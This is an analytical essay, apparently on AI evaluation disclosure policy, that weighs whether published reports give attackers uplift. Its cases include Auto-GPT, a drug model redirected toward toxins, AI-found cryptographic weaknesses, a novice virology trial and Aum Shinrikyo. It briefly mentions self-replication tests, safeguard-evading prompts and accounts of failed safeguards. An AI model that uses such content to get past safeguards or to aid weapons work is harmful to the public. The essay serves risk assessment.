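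The small gain from the full paper may also mean that withholding details protects little, because a capable agent could do almost as well from a summary. The researchers draw this lesson for tool developers, concluding that keeping code private doesn't by itself prevent other people from obtaining a tool's capabilities. For an evaluation report, it would mean checking what the summary reveals as carefully as what the appendices reveal.

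A paper about a tool is also more useful to an agent than a typical evaluation report, because it explains how to build something, while a report mostly records how well a model did on a test. So 7.7 points is probably an overestimate of what a redacted report would add, even allowing for memorization.

A report's account of elicitation is the part most like a building guide, and a side experiment in *ReproBAIT* suggests that elicitation can matter a great deal. *ReproBAIT* reran the ProteinMPNN task with different supporting software around three of the agents, allowing three hours and one attempt each. The change moved the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by at most 1.6 points. Kimi K3's score with the full paper fell from 71.9% to zero, probably because the model could not use the new software's tools properly. A single attempt is weak evidence, but a note on which setup works with which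 model could have helped a Kimi K3 user more than the whole ProteinMPNN paper.

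## What a report can contain that no public source holds

Every evaluation report contains something new, if only a score, because nobody had run that test on that model before. The skeptic's third premise is that the new parts have no practical use. That is clearly true of some parts but much less clear for others, so it makes sense to check each kind of content separately.

### Four kinds of new content

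The baker in the mountain town could know every fact about flour and altitude and still suspect that nobody can bake good rye bread up there. Hearing that a bakery in the next valley does it wouldn't teach the baker how, but it would be a reason to try again after ten bad loaves. Similarly, a finding that something is possible can be new even when all the facts behind it are public, because nobody knew whether those facts were enough.

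A ranking shows which options work best or which ones fail. It can be new information because there are often far too many options for anyone to try them all. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ordinary chemistry. One type of reaction and a few hundred building blocks can produce tens of thousands of possible solutions to a problem, and with five types of reaction the number is around 10²². A catalog may list every building block without showing which combinations are worth trying.

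A curated set of tasks with a scoring rubric contains experts' judgment about which problems matter and what a good answer must include. It lowers the synthesis barrier because the material is already assembled, and it lets readers grade their own work. Repeated attempts helped in the experiment on rebuilding biology software, but someone can only keep the best attempt if they can tell which one it is.

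Finally, a report can contain an idea for a method, which combines known things in a way the reader had not thought of. Ideas are the hardest content to redact because a whole idea may fit in one sentence.

An invented example shows how differently these can help. Suppose a team can choose among ten approaches to a problem, exactly one of which works. The team can't tell which one, but it has the skill to carry out any of the ten and money for three full attempts.

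| What the team learns from a report | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| That one of the ten approaches works | 30%, or 60% if the news persuades the team to pay for six attempts |
| How to recognize a failing approach halfway through (a rubric) | 50% |
| That five particular approaches fail | 60% |
| Which three approaches are best, including the one that works | 100% |

With the rubric, the team can abandon four approaches after using half the resources of a full attempt on each, and still complete one full attempt, so it can try five of the ten. The list of failures helps as much as doubling the budget, even though such a list looks harmless. Knowing that something is possible affects whether the team starts and how long it keeps going, but doesn't improve any single attempt. If none of the ten approaches works, the team needs an idea for a new one.

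Three real disclosures illustrate this, though only one comes from an evaluation report. The useful questions about each are what it revealed, what was already public, what it added, and who could use that addition.

### GPT-4's system card and Auto-GPT

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, released in March 2023, described preliminary tests by the Alignment Research Center, the parent organization of ARC Evals. The testers wanted to know whether the model could act on its own, for example by earning money and setting up copies of itself. They ran GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it execute code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The model failed to replicate itself. The card's description was a few sentences long and included no code.

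About two weeks later Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT, the program that he later told ARC Evals the description had inspired.

Most of what Richards needed was already public. LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, came out in October 2022. ARC Evals cites it as a reason to think that something like Auto-GPT would soon have appeared anyway, because LangChain's developers worked independently and before ARC Evals had published anything. *ReAct*, a paper by Yao, Zhao and colleagues on having language models alternate between reasoning and taking actions, also came out that October. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released BabyAGI, a program similar to Auto-GPT, within days of Auto-GPT's release, though Nakajima could have read the system card too.

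The system card therefore added an idea, and perhaps encouraged readers by showing that serious people thought it worth testing. The idea came from a test the model had failed, so readers can learn what to try next even from a result that is reassuring about the model.

Any competent programmer with access to GPT-4 could use the idea, and there were many of them. This makes it more likely that the description had some effect, but also that someone would have built such a program without it. If ARC Evals is right, the description brought a program like Auto-GPT forward by perhaps weeks or months. Nobody can separate its effect from that of GPT-4 itself, which came out on the same day and was much better at such tasks than earlier models.

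ARC Evals still redacted its next report, even though doing so went against its own best guess about the risk and it guessed that most people with a stake in the decision would have approved of publishing more. It invited safety researchers to ask for the missing material and planned to share some of it with AI developers and policymakers.

The report withheld, among other things, a detailed account of where agents fail. Such an account would show which problems to fix first, so there was a case for leaving it out. But redactions like these would not have prevented Auto-GPT, because Richards had only a brief outline to work from, and the redacted report still outlined how its agents worked.

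### A drug-discovery model turned toward toxic molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at a small American drug company whose AI model proposed new drug molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. To prepare for a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons, the researchers made the model favor toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons and many were new. The researchers made none of them, and they withheld the list and important details of the method.

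The paper acknowledged that comparable software and data were already publicly available, which is the main reason for thinking that it was redundant. Anyone able to repeat the experiment could probably have designed it unaided, once they had thought of doing it.

It is less clear whether they would have thought of it. The researchers at the company had spent years using computers to predict toxicity so that they could avoid it, and they wrote that they had not considered misuse before the conference invitation. If specialists could overlook the idea for that long, it was not obvious to everyone with the right skills. But these specialists were trying to cure diseases. Someone who wanted a poison, and knew that a model could recognize poisons, would have found the idea much easier to reach.

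Derek Lowe, a chemist who writes a blog hosted by the journal *Science*, had a different reason to doubt that the result would matter much to an attacker. He argued that people who want to cause havoc with chemicals don't need new ones, because the old ones are bad enough. His argument concerns *v*, the value of having the knowledge, and it holds even if the idea was completely original.

The list of molecules would have been an unreliable ranking. Alampara and colleagues write that in chemistry "every prediction bears the burden of proof through experimental validation". Results can depend on conditions that nobody controls, such as seasonal changes in a laboratory, and chemists mention these only privately, if at all. Some of the 40,000 candidates would presumably have been much less toxic than predicted, or too hard to make. Finding out which would take a well-equipped laboratory and people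 who knew how to use it, and a group with both could have made an older weapon instead.

The paper added an idea and evidence that carrying it out on a computer took little time and little money. The people best able to use the paper had the least need for it, which suggests that the uplift for any one group was small, except possibly for a program that specifically wanted something new.

The publicity may have mattered more. Radiolab, an American radio show, called its episode about the experiment "40,000 Recipes for Murder", although a molecule's structure doesn't explain how to make it. Coverage like that reaches people who would never read the journal, and it could raise the number of attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed. It also reached chemists who had never considered how others might misuse their software, and the researchers published partly to warn them.

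### Cryptographic weaknesses that nobody has named

In a joint statement posted on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, that they pose no immediate threat to the public, and that they do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

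The general possibility that AI could find weaknesses in cryptography was already public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks found with an AI model, one on a proposed signature scheme and the other on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic could describe them openly because they affected no system in use. In September, Pimpale's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) argued that AI might break the mathematics behind public-key encryption, which secures most web traffic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on November 25 that AI companies were almost certainly withholding discoveries of this kind.

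On November 30 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the article's list of sensitive fields, which includes factoring whole numbers and computing discrete logarithms. Attackers would have learned almost nothing from the leaked list, because it is already widely known that today's public-key encryption depends on those problems being hard to solve.

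A more revealing document was the advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on December 2. It told the owners of systems holding classified information to hurry to post-quantum cryptography, and it named no broken algorithm. On the same day, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, worked out a likely answer. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, reasoned roughly as follows:

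1. The attack probably runs on ordinary computers. A new quantum method would not be a serious threat without a big advance in quantum computers as well, and the NSA mentioned no such advance.
2. The NSA told owners to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones. (Elliptic curves are the basis of one common type of public-key encryption.) The instruction therefore covered the popular 256-bit curves, including one called P-256.
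3. The NSA did not ask owners to look for RSA, the other common type. It even accepted RSA and one of the larger curves as stopgaps.

Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. The NSA's advice about what to replace first was in effect a ranking of what was weakest, and it would be hard to write useful advice without revealing this. Mowshowitz notes that Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256 the next day.

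Readers can easily fill a gap when they can check their guesses, as a smaller episode that week showed. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on a separate Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title. A hash is a code computed from a text. Nobody can simply work backward from it to the text, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. The title was public by the next morning. Blacking out one word of a test question may fail for the same reason if only a few words would fit.

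Valsorda's answer is still an inference, and int08h answers "No idea" when asked how bad the weakness is. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Breaking P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers would call it broken if a method took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is 268 million times faster. But a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to carry out that method.

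By December 5, the joint statement added little about the target. It confirmed that the weaknesses were mathematical and that AI companies had found them while testing models. It also revealed that two companies had found weaknesses separately, though not whether they were the same ones. The separate discoveries may be the most useful detail to a rival, because they suggest that a strong model and a good team are enough to find such weaknesses. They also suggest that a rival with both would soon have found them without being told.

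### What the news that a result exists is worth

Cryptography has a well-documented example of what such news can do. Around 1970, experts at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, assumed that two people could not exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis, who worked there, later recalled in *The History of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody had any incentive to look for something so clearly impossible. Then Ellis came across an old telephone company report about hiding speech under noise, which made him doubt the assumption. He proved that a system without a shared secret could exist, but he couldn't find a practical one.

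Ellis's colleagues now knew there was something to look for, but for more than three years they failed to find it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, heard about the problem and solved it almost at once. Knowing there was something to look for had mattered a great deal, since nobody had been looking before, but most of the people who knew could do nothing with that knowledge.

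The 2026 announcement is probably similar. A novice can't use the news that an unnamed algorithm has an undisclosed flaw. A state with skilled mathematicians and a strong AI model can assign more of both to the problem. It might also keep more of the encrypted traffic it intercepts, in the hope of reading it later, though the NSA says adversaries are already collecting such traffic. A state that found the weaknesses years ago learns only that its secret is about to lose its value. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had already found them, a question nobody without access to classified information can answer.

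*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) comes closest to addressing what secrecy can achieve here. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports caution about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few AI companies. On this view, withholding a method gives defenders time only until someone else finds it.

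The US government seems to want more than a delay in publication. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government asked the companies to pause this line of research, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the results. VandeHei also reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, the withheld work could be far more valuable to a thief than anything in the announcement. The announcement may still have done harm by revealing to potential thieves that there was something to steal.

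Partial disclosure can also hurt defenders. Soghoian worries that people who know only that something is wrong will replace their systems in a panic, and that rushed changes can take important services down. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. An attacker loses little by following up a hint that may be wrong, but a bank has to decide whether the same hint justifies rebuilding its systems.

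### Which parts of a report could help an attacker

Premise 3 holds for aggregate scores. GPT-6 Astra's overall score on the virology test doesn't show which answers were right, so a reader can't use it to decide which ones to trust. At most it helps someone pick a strong model, and developers already advertise their strongest models. Comparisons with experts and statements of a test's limits are about as harmless.

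Scores become more useful to an attacker as they get more detailed. A report that scored a model on each step of an attack would show where an attacker could rely on the model and where they would need a human specialist. Those scores would amount to a ranking, even if the report gave only numbers. Refusal rates for individual models are a mild example, because they show which models are most likely to answer. Anyone could find this out by asking the models, but the companies might notice the questions.

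Notes on elicitation often rank prompts and supporting software, and accounts of which safeguards failed are often rankings too. These probably provide more uplift than anything else evaluators are tempted to publish, at least until the developer changes the model. A full rubric for a hazardous task might provide as much and would stay accurate for longer. None of the three disclosures included one, so the case against publishing rubrics rests on reasoning about how people would use them rather than on an example of someone doing so.

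A finding that something is possible is most useful when it is specific and unexpected, and when readers have the means to search for the remaining details. The general claim that AI might help with biological weapons is no longer unexpected. Findings about what is possible are also hard to keep secret, because warning defenders usually means telling them what to defend.

Ideas are harder to judge because the people who come up with them can't easily tell how obvious they are. Evaluators could ask a few vetted specialists who haven't seen the report to spend an afternoon listing ways they would attack the problem. If the idea is on most of the lists, publishing it reveals little. If it is on none of them, redacting the details won't help much, because the idea itself is the new information.

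## Whether novices could use what a report tells them

A rubric or a list of failures helps only someone who can act on it. The skeptic's fourth premise is that people who lack the knowledge behind an attack could not use it if they had it. The usual argument for this is that laboratory biology is partly a craft. Novices can learn what to do from a document, but they can't get from it the manual skill or judgment that comes with practice.

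### What counts as tacit knowledge

A new baker can read that dough is ready when it feels smooth and springs back, but may not know how that feels until they have kneaded a few dozen loaves. This kind of know-how is called tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay for SecureBio (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), distinguishes three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that somebody could write down, and perhaps has, but that is hard to find. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members know how to work together.

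No report can pass on muscle memory or turn strangers into a practiced team. A rubric could pass on weak tacit knowledge, because experts put their unwritten judgment on paper when they write one. OpenAI's 60 questions on tacit knowledge must also be mostly about the weak kind, since the other kinds would be hard to fit into a multiple-choice question.

Jia and colleagues think it matters more how long a skill takes to learn. These are their estimates:

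| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Handling tools and samples cleanly | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common problems | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Working out why something failed when no source describes the failure | Years |

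The estimates are based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on measurements. If an attack requires the skills at the bottom of the table, premise 4 is fairly likely to be true, but if the skills at the top are enough, a determined novice could learn them within months.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic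 and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The warm-up task was measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. A final task was measuring an amount of RNA. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions for reaching it. They worked without a teacher for up to 156 hours, chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

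| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

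Four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, those with models did significantly better at growing cells (79.7% against 62.5%).

The result surprised most of the experts and practiced forecasters who had made predictions, according to METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial. On average, they had expected 27% of people with models and 12% of those without to complete the core tasks. The result also looks very different from those on computer-based tasks, where Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found novices far more accurate with models.

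But the trial could not rule out a useful effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The 95% range for the difference in success rate on the core tasks runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with models to 6.9 points higher, and a gain of 6.9 points would have doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

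The study also found signs of modest help. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the four main tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step in 21 cases. In an analysis added afterward, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The most natural reading is that mid-2025 models helped novices somewhat but did not transform what they could do.

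### From an assistant to a document

The participants had an assistant that would answer any question, and it made no measurable difference to whether they completed the core tasks. The skeptic can argue that a report would probably have helped even less, because readers can't ask it questions.

The trial's disappointing result probably carries over to a report that consists mostly of scores, but it doesn't carry over to every document. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any AI evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports. The trial measured how much certain models helped people who already had the internet, mostly undergraduates, in a well-equipped laboratory. Both groups could read anything online, so the comparison doesn't measure what a document adds. People who gained little from the models may still learn a lot from a good document.

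Interactive help from models was also not clearly better than help from static sources. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Like a report, a video can't answer questions, but it shows what a skilled person's hands are doing. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The heaviest users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

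### What the notebooks showed

The trial also seems to support the broader claim that a lack of information wasn't what stopped the participants, since most of them failed despite having more information than they could ever read. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, tested this interpretation in November 2026 by reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models.

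They started with the DNA task, in which a participant had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them before doing any laboratory work. Making these choices takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 participants with models as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of those 56 finished the task, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to have stopped the other 44.

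But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. The notebooks recorded which pieces people used. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of all 56.

Thirty-one people took a plan into the laboratory that was bound to fail. If someone had given them the right plan and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who chose correctly, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task instead of 12. Doubling the success rate would be a large effect for one line of information, but the estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at everything else.

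The published counts suggest that the DNA task also lowered the main result. About 14 people with models produced the virus, which they could attempt only after successfully growing cells. Only four of them completed all three core tasks, so the other ten or so apparently lacked only the DNA task. In the internet-only group, about nine people produced the virus, and four of them had not completed the DNA task. Bad advice on the DNA task may therefore have hidden some of the benefit the models gave on the other tasks, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

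All this weakens the claim that information was not the obstacle. The participants had plenty of information, but some of what they relied on was wrong and they couldn't tell. They could have their DNA sequenced within a day, but the result could show that the product was wrong without showing which of their choices had caused the error.

Skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The recount covers only one task, so we can't learn from it what stopped people from producing the virus.

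The 2026 models avoid several of the 2025 models' mistakes. They also cope much better with badly written questions, as Rodriguez and colleagues found too. That matters for novices because they often don't know what details to include. This is evidence that the models give better advice, but it would take another trial to find out how many more people would succeed in the laboratory. METR suggests running trials like this one about twice a year.

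### How long inexperience lasts

Jia and colleagues go further and argue that laboratory inexperience is a poor safeguard. They note how many people have overcome it. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, some 7,500 students compete each year in an international contest to engineer biological systems, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Instructions are easy to find, and many procedures work even when done imperfectly.

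In a passage from the essay that Turner (2026) quotes in *October 2026 links*, Jia and colleagues estimate that people can learn many of the skills for producing viruses in days and become competent within a few weeks. They don't claim that this would prepare someone to develop a biological weapon. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to harm may not need it.

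The number of degrees is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that people can learn these skills from teachers, in laboratories that somebody else has stocked. Active Site's trial is a harder test because nobody taught the participants, and its results partly support each side. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells to the required standard. Experts had expected this to be difficult, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. But only 12% of the same group produced the virus in eight weeks. They worked half days and divided their time among several tasks, so this result doesn't refute the estimate of a few weeks, but it makes that estimate look optimistic.

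Other researchers, including Peppin and colleagues, put more weight on equipment, materials and long practice. They can reasonably answer Jia and colleagues by pointing to the conditions in Active Site's trial. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials, a sequencing service and hourly pay. They did the tasks as separate exercises and never had to use the product of one in the next. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show that a participant could set up a working laboratory or complete such a project alone.

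The trial's success rate of about 6% is therefore probably much too high an estimate for an ordinary person working alone for eight weeks. The participants were also somewhat unusual, since half came from biological fields and those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. But a real attacker could take longer, choose an easier project or recruit someone with experience.

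The two sides are partly talking about different obstacles. Jia and colleagues are mostly right that the basic skills can be learned, and their critics are right that someone who learns them still needs a laboratory. If the missing laboratory is what stops most novices, premise 4 is true of them whatever they read, because a document can't supply equipment. But then the protection depends on novices lacking money and access. Some have more of both than others, and one who practices in a laboratory for a year is no longer much of a novice.

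Novices also differ a good deal in ability. In the internet-only group, 18% of people completed the DNA task, but at least five of the roughly nine who produced the virus completed it. This means a few people were good at most of the work. A document that doesn't help the average novice might still help people like these, and an average over 76 participants would hardly show the effect.

### Help from models and help from reports

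For AI models, the trial is a snapshot of mid-2025, and it gives little reassurance about current ones.

The lesson for reports is that correct, specific and trustworthy guidance can help a novice, while a large supply of doubtful guidance may not. A document by named specialists could be more trustworthy than a chatbot, because a reader who can't judge the content can at least judge who wrote it. But evaluation reports rarely contain such guidance. A model's score on a virology test or a redacted sample question would not have shown any of the 31 people with an unworkable plan the right one.

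The paper by Hong and colleagues is itself an evaluation report, about skills that someone making a virus would need. It describes what the participants had to achieve and how the staff measured it, but leaves out step-by-step procedures. An advisory board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing the paper and approved it. A novice with bad intentions could learn from it that videos are helpful and that mid-2025 models are unreliable on DNA, neither of which would help them much.

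Rodriguez and colleagues print the correct answer to the DNA task. Printing it is harmless because the answer refers to the numbered pieces in that trial and the task involved nothing dangerous. A report that printed the equivalent answer for a hazardous project would give novices what many participants in the trial lacked.

Premise 4 fails most clearly when a report comes with material that a novice can use without understanding it, such as a working attack program, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, or a copy of a model that researchers trained to be dangerous for a test. This is Shevlane and Dafoe's "script kiddie" case, and it is most serious in cybersecurity, where running the program may be most of the attack. In biology, ready-made files can cover only the computer work, and somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

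AI agents may widen this exception. If an agent can turn a description into a working program, as in AISI's experiment with biological software, a novice may not need the authors to release the code. For now, the clearest cases are still the files that authors attach. Benchmark releases deserve the closest checking, because other researchers often need the test files to repeat the work, and novices can often run those files too.

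## What mid-tier groups and state programs could gain

Unlike a novice, a group with a few biologists and some money can follow a methods section or act on a list of failures. An evaluation report could therefore help such a group if it contains something that nobody in the group knows. The skeptic's fifth premise is that this doesn't happen, because anyone who could use such knowledge already has it.

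The premise looks weakest for mid-tier groups, which are the most likely to be in the Goldilocks zone. Their members know what they studied, and they can look up much more if someone thinks to look. But they can't easily ask for advice, because a group planning an attack risks exposure each time it consults an outsider. Ten scientists working in secret therefore have less knowledge to draw on than ten working openly, and a document can partly replace the outside advice they lack.

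How much published information helps a group depends on what the group lacks. Lewis and colleagues point out that information may be particularly hazardous when it can substitute for a missing resource. A rich group without the right specialist would gain most from written expert judgment, while specialists without money would gain most from learning about a cheaper approach. Plans for a nuclear weapon would help neither, because only large, state-like organizations could build one even with perfect knowledge. A mid-tier group with the plans is hardly better off than a novice with them.

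### What Aum Shinrikyo had and where it failed

The best-documented mid-tier group is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that ran the most extensive biological weapons program known outside a government. It began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members and controlled some two dozen properties in Japan. By then its leader, Shoko Asahara, had decided that it should hasten the apocalypse. The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological program had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

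Much of what outsiders know about the program comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. The study drew on interviews with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Nobody seems to have questioned them in detail about the biological work before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons, which had caused casualties.

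In the early 1990s the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce two biological agents and released large amounts of what it had made, apparently without harming anyone. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stressed that the cult failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation. The cult's chemical program did more damage. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the cult's nerve gas attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

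According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult's biological efforts most likely failed because it never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. The cult was also bad at production and spraying, so it would probably have failed later even with a dangerous strain.

A shortage of published information explains little of this. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult lacked neither money nor relevant information. They speculate that it hoped to use a method scientists had recently published, though Bleek thinks that method was almost certainly beyond the members' abilities.

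The cult did lack the right practical skills. Its chief biologist was a virologist who was working with a different type of organism. When Richard Danzig presented the study, he said that work on biological weapons takes a "hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". If he is right, a document would help a mid-tier group more with chemical weapons than with biological ones.

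The cult also ignored evidence that its product was useless and sprayed it near government buildings and military bases. Mice had shown no toxic effects from it, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned never became ill.

The cult's organization made such mistakes hard to correct. Senior members ran the projects themselves and, according to CNAS, often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Danzig and colleagues found that the people in charge were poorly placed to judge the work and that secrecy limited the skills the cult could draw on. Fear of the police also set the work back, even though the police were remarkably lax. After they arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

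Aum is therefore not a clear counterexample to premise 5, because it doesn't clearly belong in the Goldilocks zone for either chemical or biological weapons. The people in its chemical program already had the relevant knowledge and could use it, so *q* was about 1. Those in its biological program had much of the knowledge but couldn't apply it, so *v* was close to zero.

But as Bleek warns, one very strange case is a poor guide to other groups, and Aum's biological program was badly run. An example with invented numbers shows why how well a group is run matters. If a project has five hurdles and a badly run group has a 30% chance of clearing each one, its chance of clearing all five is about 0.24%. A document that removes one hurdle raises that to 0.81%, a gain of about 0.6 percentage points. A well-run group with an 80% chance at each of four hurdles and a 30% chance at the fifth starts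 at about 12%, and a document that removes the fifth hurdle raises that to 41%. The well-run group gains about fifty times as much from the same kind of help.

Aum's failure is thus reassuring about groups like Aum, but much less so about an equally rich but better managed one. Even Aum returned to biological weapons after each failure, and its persistence with chemical weapons succeeded.

### What a report could have changed

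If Aum had been able to read a modern evaluation report, the cult might have used the scores to find a model that could do some of the work of the specialist it lacked, but the scores themselves would not have helped it make anything.

A full rubric could have done more. Asahara depended on project leaders who exaggerated, and a list of what a sound product must achieve would have let him check their claims without understanding the science. A rubric could therefore help correct a fault in an organization as well as a gap in its knowledge. But it would have worked only if someone with authority wanted to hear bad news, and the cult had already disregarded a simple test on mice.

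Aum might have benefited most from a ranking of chemical and biological weapons. The cult worked on both at once and ended up relying on chemical weapons because its biological ones had failed. A credible document explaining in 1990 which program better suited its people and equipment could have saved it years. A modern report would add little on this point, because histories of Aum already make the comparison.

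Those histories raise the same problem as evaluation reports, because a later group could use an account of a failed weapons program to avoid its mistakes. Danzig and colleagues obscured some details to avoid helping terrorists, but published the rest.

It is also hard to predict how such a group would interpret what it read. After his followers' repeated failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their effort. Al-Qaeda took similar warnings as a reason to start a program. A report about what AI can do for terrorists could encourage one group and discourage another, whatever its technical content.

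### What a state program already has

There is a strong case that a state would learn nothing technical from published tests. It can hire specialists and run its own tests on any public model, using questions based on secret work that outside evaluators have never seen. It may even have a leading model's weights, since Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite experts who believe that determined state actors could steal them. A state with the weights could remove the safeguards and run any tests it liked, and it would learn far more from those than from a redacted summary of someone else's tests.

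Barnett and Thiergart add that sophisticated actors may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to put effort into getting help from an AI. In that case, a report about the model would be even less useful to them than the model itself. But Barnett and Thiergart were writing in 2024, and they limit their argument to models that don't significantly exceed human abilities. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has scored well above expert virologists on a test of practical knowledge, and AI models have found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. By Barnett and Thiergart's reasoning, states now have more reason to invest in getting the most out of AI.

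The skeptic's argument also applies best to the strongest states, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against "cherry-picking the most capable actors". Its strength depends, too, on what is published. In their example of AI text generators, a range of actors might be able to rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside the AI research community could have come up with the original idea.

State programs also differ in expertise. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that if scientists had openly published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, countries such as India and Pakistan would have been more able to destroy each other's cities. Both countries had scientists, but neither yet had that knowledge. A new weapons program in a country with few specialists doesn't have to hide from its own country's police, but it otherwise resembles a mid-tier group more than a great power's program.

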